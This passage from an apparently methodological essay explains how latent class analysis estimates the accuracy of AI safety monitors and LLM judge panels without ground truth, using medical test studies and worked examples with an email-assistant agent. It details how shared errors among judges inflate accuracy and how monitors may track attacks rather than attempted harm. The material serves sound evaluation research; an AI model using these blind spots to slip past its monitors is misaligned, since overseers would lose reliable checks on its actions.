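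LLM judges have the same problem when evaluators use two agents as the two populations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so evaluators can't in general assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another.

### When the tests share errors

With three tests, evaluators can skip the algorithm. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for the estimates that also show what goes wrong when tests share errors. Write p₁ for the share of runs that monitor 1 flags, and c₁₂ for how much more often monitors 1 and 2 flag the same run than they would by chance. The estimated sensitivity of monitor 1 is:

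Se₁ = p₁ + √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃) × √((1 − π) / π)

In the example, each monitor flags 26% of runs, and both monitors in any pair flag the same 17% of runs, so every c is 0.17 − 0.26², or 0.1024. With a prevalence of 20%, the formula gives 0.26 + 0.32 × 2 = 0.90.

The formula counts all agreement between two monitors as evidence that both detect the condition. If monitors 1 and 2 also make the same mistakes, c₁₂ rises and both look better than they are. Monitor 3 looks worse, because c₁₂ is on the bottom of the fraction in its formula. Suppose the errors of monitors 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, which is about what researchers have found for related language models:

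| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 23.5% |
| Monitors 1 and 2: sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 90% | 95% / 95% |
| Monitor 3: sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 90% | 74% / 89% |

If the first two tests were related LLM judges and the third a human reviewer, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the human was the weakest of the three. No goodness-of-fit check could detect the mistake, because the true values with shared errors and the wrong estimates without them predict exactly the same number of runs for every pattern.

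Pepe and Janes show that the bias can be large in real data. They took three hearing tests on 666 people for whom a gold standard was also available, and fitted the model without it:

| | Latent class estimate | Against the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1: sensitivity / specificity | 84.1% / 87.1% | 66.4% / 59.9% |
| Test 2: sensitivity / specificity | 76.2% / 86.7% | 62.5% / 64.0% |
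| Test 3: sensitivity / specificity | 89.8% / 68.8% | 75.1% / 46.3% |

The model made three poor tests look fairly good. It estimated a 99% chance of hearing impairment for the 207 people who were positive on every test, but only 63% of them were impaired. For the 162 people who were negative on every test, it estimated a 1% chance, but 23% were impaired.

A fourth test provides more observations than the basic model needs, so evaluators can add shared errors to the model. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, the two most common ways to do this are to add a term for each pair of tests that may err together, and to give each patient a hidden trait, such as the severity of the disease, that affects several tests.

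Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong dependence structure for such models can bias every estimate, and that with few tests the usual comparisons of fit may not reveal which structure is wrong. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which several models fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. Evaluators who won't assume a particular structure can only obtain a range of possible values. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches this conclusion for panels of language model judges, and relies on outside evidence about the judges' accuracy to narrow the range.

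### The Campylobacter study

Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, took unusual care in applying these models to tests for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of bacterial diarrhoea. The standard test is to grow the bacteria from a stool sample, but they are fragile and sometimes die before they can grow.

The study used samples from 623 patients at two French hospitals. Each sample went through five tests: the culture, a test for the bacteria's DNA, and three immunological tests that detect bacterial antigens (molecules that antibodies recognize). All five were negative for 522 patients and positive for 41. Asselineau and colleagues compared three models. The first assumed that the tests' errors were independent, the second allowed errors to be correlated across all five tests, and the third allowed correlation only among the three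 immunological tests, because they work in a similar way.

The independent model predicted that 34 patients would have five positive results, and the third model predicted 40. The third model also had the best overall fit and was the only one that the overall tests of fit didn't reject, though only narrowly. Checks on individual pairs of diagnostic tests still found unexplained agreement in two pairs.

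The third model estimated that 10.5% of patients were infected, compared with 9.0% according to the culture, and that the culture caught 82.1% of infections (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 90.1%). It estimated sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2% and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1% for the two best immunological tests. Using the culture as the reference had made the newer tests look worse on both measures.

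These results are believable for reasons beyond the fit. The estimates agree with what biologists already knew, that the culture misses infections but rarely gives false alarms. Removing any one of the immunological tests barely changed the results. Asselineau and colleagues also ran the fitting from 100 different starting points, because the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally the best. The condition is also clear, since the bacteria are either in the sample or not. Asselineau and colleagues warn that in other settings the hidden class may be a related but different condition.

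### What the hidden class represents

That warning is the most serious objection to using the method on safety monitors. The three monitors in the worked example are all attack detectors like monitor A, and their errors are independent once we know whether an attack was present. The analysis correctly finds a class that covers 20% of runs and that each monitor detects with 90% sensitivity and specificity, but that class is the runs containing an attack. Only 10% of runs contain attempted harm, which each monitor detects with 74% sensitivity and 79% specificity.

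An evaluator who called the hidden class "attempted harm" would overstate both the monitors' accuracy and the number of attempts, even though the independence assumption holds here and the model fits. More runs would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

Adding a different kind of monitor doesn't necessarily help. Suppose some of the three are harm detectors like monitor B. The class that the analysis finds depends on which kind is in the majority:

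| Panel | Hidden class | Share of runs | Attack detector: sensitivity / specificity | Harm detector: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attack detectors | Attack presence | 20% | 90% / 90% | – |
| Two attack detectors, one harm detector | Attack presence | 20% | 90% / 90% | 42% / 88% |
| One attack detector, two harm detectors | Attempted harm | 10% | 74% / 79% | 90% / 90% |

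In the second panel, the only monitor that detects attempted harm gets the worst score. So latent class analysis can't choose the target condition. Whoever picks the tests largely chooses it, perhaps without noticing. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) state the underlying assumption that all the tests correspond to the same disease state.

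Using two detectors of each kind would at least reveal the problem. The two attack detectors would agree with each other more than a single hidden class could explain, and a goodness-of-fit test should detect this excess agreement if there are enough runs.

The same problem may have affected a medical study. In *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis*, Beltrame, Guerriero and colleagues (2017) evaluated tests for a parasitic worm in 373 people, most of them recent asylum seekers from Africa. When the reference was worm eggs seen under a microscope, 34% of one rapid antibody test's positive results counted as correct. With latent class analysis, the figure was 72%. Part of the increase is justified, because microscopy misses about half of infections. But three of the tests in the study detect antibodies, which can remain in the blood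 after an infection has ended, so the latent class treated as infected may include some people who no longer had worms. A composite standard agreed closely with the latent classes, but it was built from the same tests and would share this fault.

Evaluators can often identify the hidden class by reading some of the runs in it. In the first panel, nearly all of the 1,466 runs with three alarms contain an attack, but only about 40% contain attempted harm. Someone who read 50 of them would find about 30 in which the agent did nothing harmful and realize that the class was misnamed.

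### Dawid-Skene and panels of LLM judges

Dawid and Skene's model also works when there are more than two possible labels. It gives each observer a table of how often they choose each label for each true label. AI researchers now use the model to combine the verdicts of several LLM judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to look for wrong verdicts, treating an item as risky if the fitted model leaves its true label uncertain. This should flag items on which reliable judges disagree, but it would probably miss an item on which every judge makes the same mistake.

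LLM judges often make the same mistakes, and the Dawid-Skene model can't correct them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested the model on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Dawid-Skene got 70.7% right, while a simple majority vote got 72.0%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, Dawid-Skene did about as well as the majority vote or slightly better. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

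Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, let the judges depend on one another. Their model has a term for each pair of judges that makes the two more or less likely to vote the same way, and in its fullest version these terms can differ between positive and negative items. They tested it with six judges on three tasks and checked the combined labels against known answers:

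| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Fullest dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges doesn't always fix a model that wrongly assumes the judges vote independently. In their example, the judges vote as a bloc on positive items, usually for the right answer but sometimes for the wrong one. On negative items they lean towards the right answer but vote less uniformly, so a near-unanimous "negative" suggests that the item is positive. A method that assumes independence treats it as overwhelming evidence for "negative", and makes this mistake however many judges there are.

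These gains are encouraging, but the fullest dependent model needs many more runs than the independent one. By my count, it has 43 unknowns for six judges, compared with 13 for the independent model. The experiments also measured whether the combined labels were right, which is easier than estimating each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the model on a small labelled set.

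### Choosing the tests

Tests that work in different ways are less likely to share errors. For the email assistant, an evaluator could combine a programmatic check of the mail server, an LLM judge that reads the transcript, and a human reviewer. Human reviewers seem to differ from one another more than language models do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on its sentence questions, while its nine language models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5.

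Adding the monitor as the fourth test gives 15 observed quantities and 9 unknowns. The monitor and the judge both read the transcript, so the evaluator should allow them to share errors, which adds two unknowns, one for each class. There are then four more observed quantities than unknowns, which allows the evaluator to check the model's fit. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests may share errors, based on how the tests work, as Asselineau and colleagues did with the immunological tests.

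This panel still has weaknesses. The server check detects realized harm, while the judge and the reviewer may be detecting attempts. In the invented set of runs, harm occurred in 40 of the 100 runs with an attempt, so even a perfect server check would have a sensitivity of only 40% for attempted harm. The model can account for that only if the other tests detect blocked attempts as easily as successful ones. All four tests may also miss subtle harm in the same runs.

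### Priors and trusted labels

Evaluators with too few tests can use a Bayesian latent class analysis to add knowledge from experts or earlier studies. They first set a prior for each unknown, which states which values are plausible, and then update it with the data. For example, a check that looks for an invoice sent to an outside address should almost never raise a false alarm, so the prior for its specificity could be concentrated near 100%. Menten and Lesaffre use priors in this way for imperfect reference tests.

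A prior can't add information that the evaluator doesn't have. With two monitors in one population, for example, an evaluator who is sure that the monitors never raise false alarms will get a prevalence of 40%, and one who is sure that they flag 10% of negative runs will get 20%. Both will report narrow ranges for that estimate. Repeating the analysis with several reasonable priors shows how much of the answer comes from the data.

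A small set of trusted labels is more useful. The evaluator picks runs at random, investigates them thoroughly, and labels each for whether the intended target is present. In the expectation step, the chance that the target is present is then set to 0 or 100% for these runs instead of being estimated. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarizes later work by Albert and Dodd, who found that having such labels for even a small percentage of cases made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between tests.

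The evaluator can also use the labels to check whether the hidden class is attempted harm, provided they first examine the labelled runs separately. Suppose someone labels 500 of the 10,000 runs for attempted harm. They should find about 50 attempts, while the model with three attack detectors implies 100. Each monitor should catch about 37 of the 50, or 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 84%, which excludes the model's estimate of 90%. If the evaluator added the 500 labels to the analysis without this check, the 9,500 unlabelled runs could outweigh them and keep the hidden class close to attack presence.

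### When the method is worth using

The published version of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) asks users to justify their assumptions with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests produce their results. By that standard, latent class analysis suits a question such as whether a file left the company's network, because server logs, a network monitor and a search of the recipient's account could all provide evidence and would fail for different reasons. It suits "attempted harm" less well, because people disagree about borderline cases and most of the available tests rely on the same transcript.

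Inferring a hidden class from agreement between monitors is a poor choice when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful and another 500 are harmless but contain an alarming email. If the monitors tend to flag both kinds, the hidden class will consist almost entirely of the 500 harmless runs, because they produce nearly all of the agreement.

Fitting a latent class model to a panel of LLM judges, with no human labels, is the most tempting use of the method because it costs little, but it is probably the least reliable. The judges share errors, and they may all respond to the attack instead of the agent's action. Evaluators can still use the fitted model to choose which runs people should read, because a wrong estimate then wastes some reading time instead of becoming a published accuracy figure. A team that can afford a few hundred thorough labels on randomly chosen runs should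 collect those first, then check whether a latent class model makes the estimates more precise.
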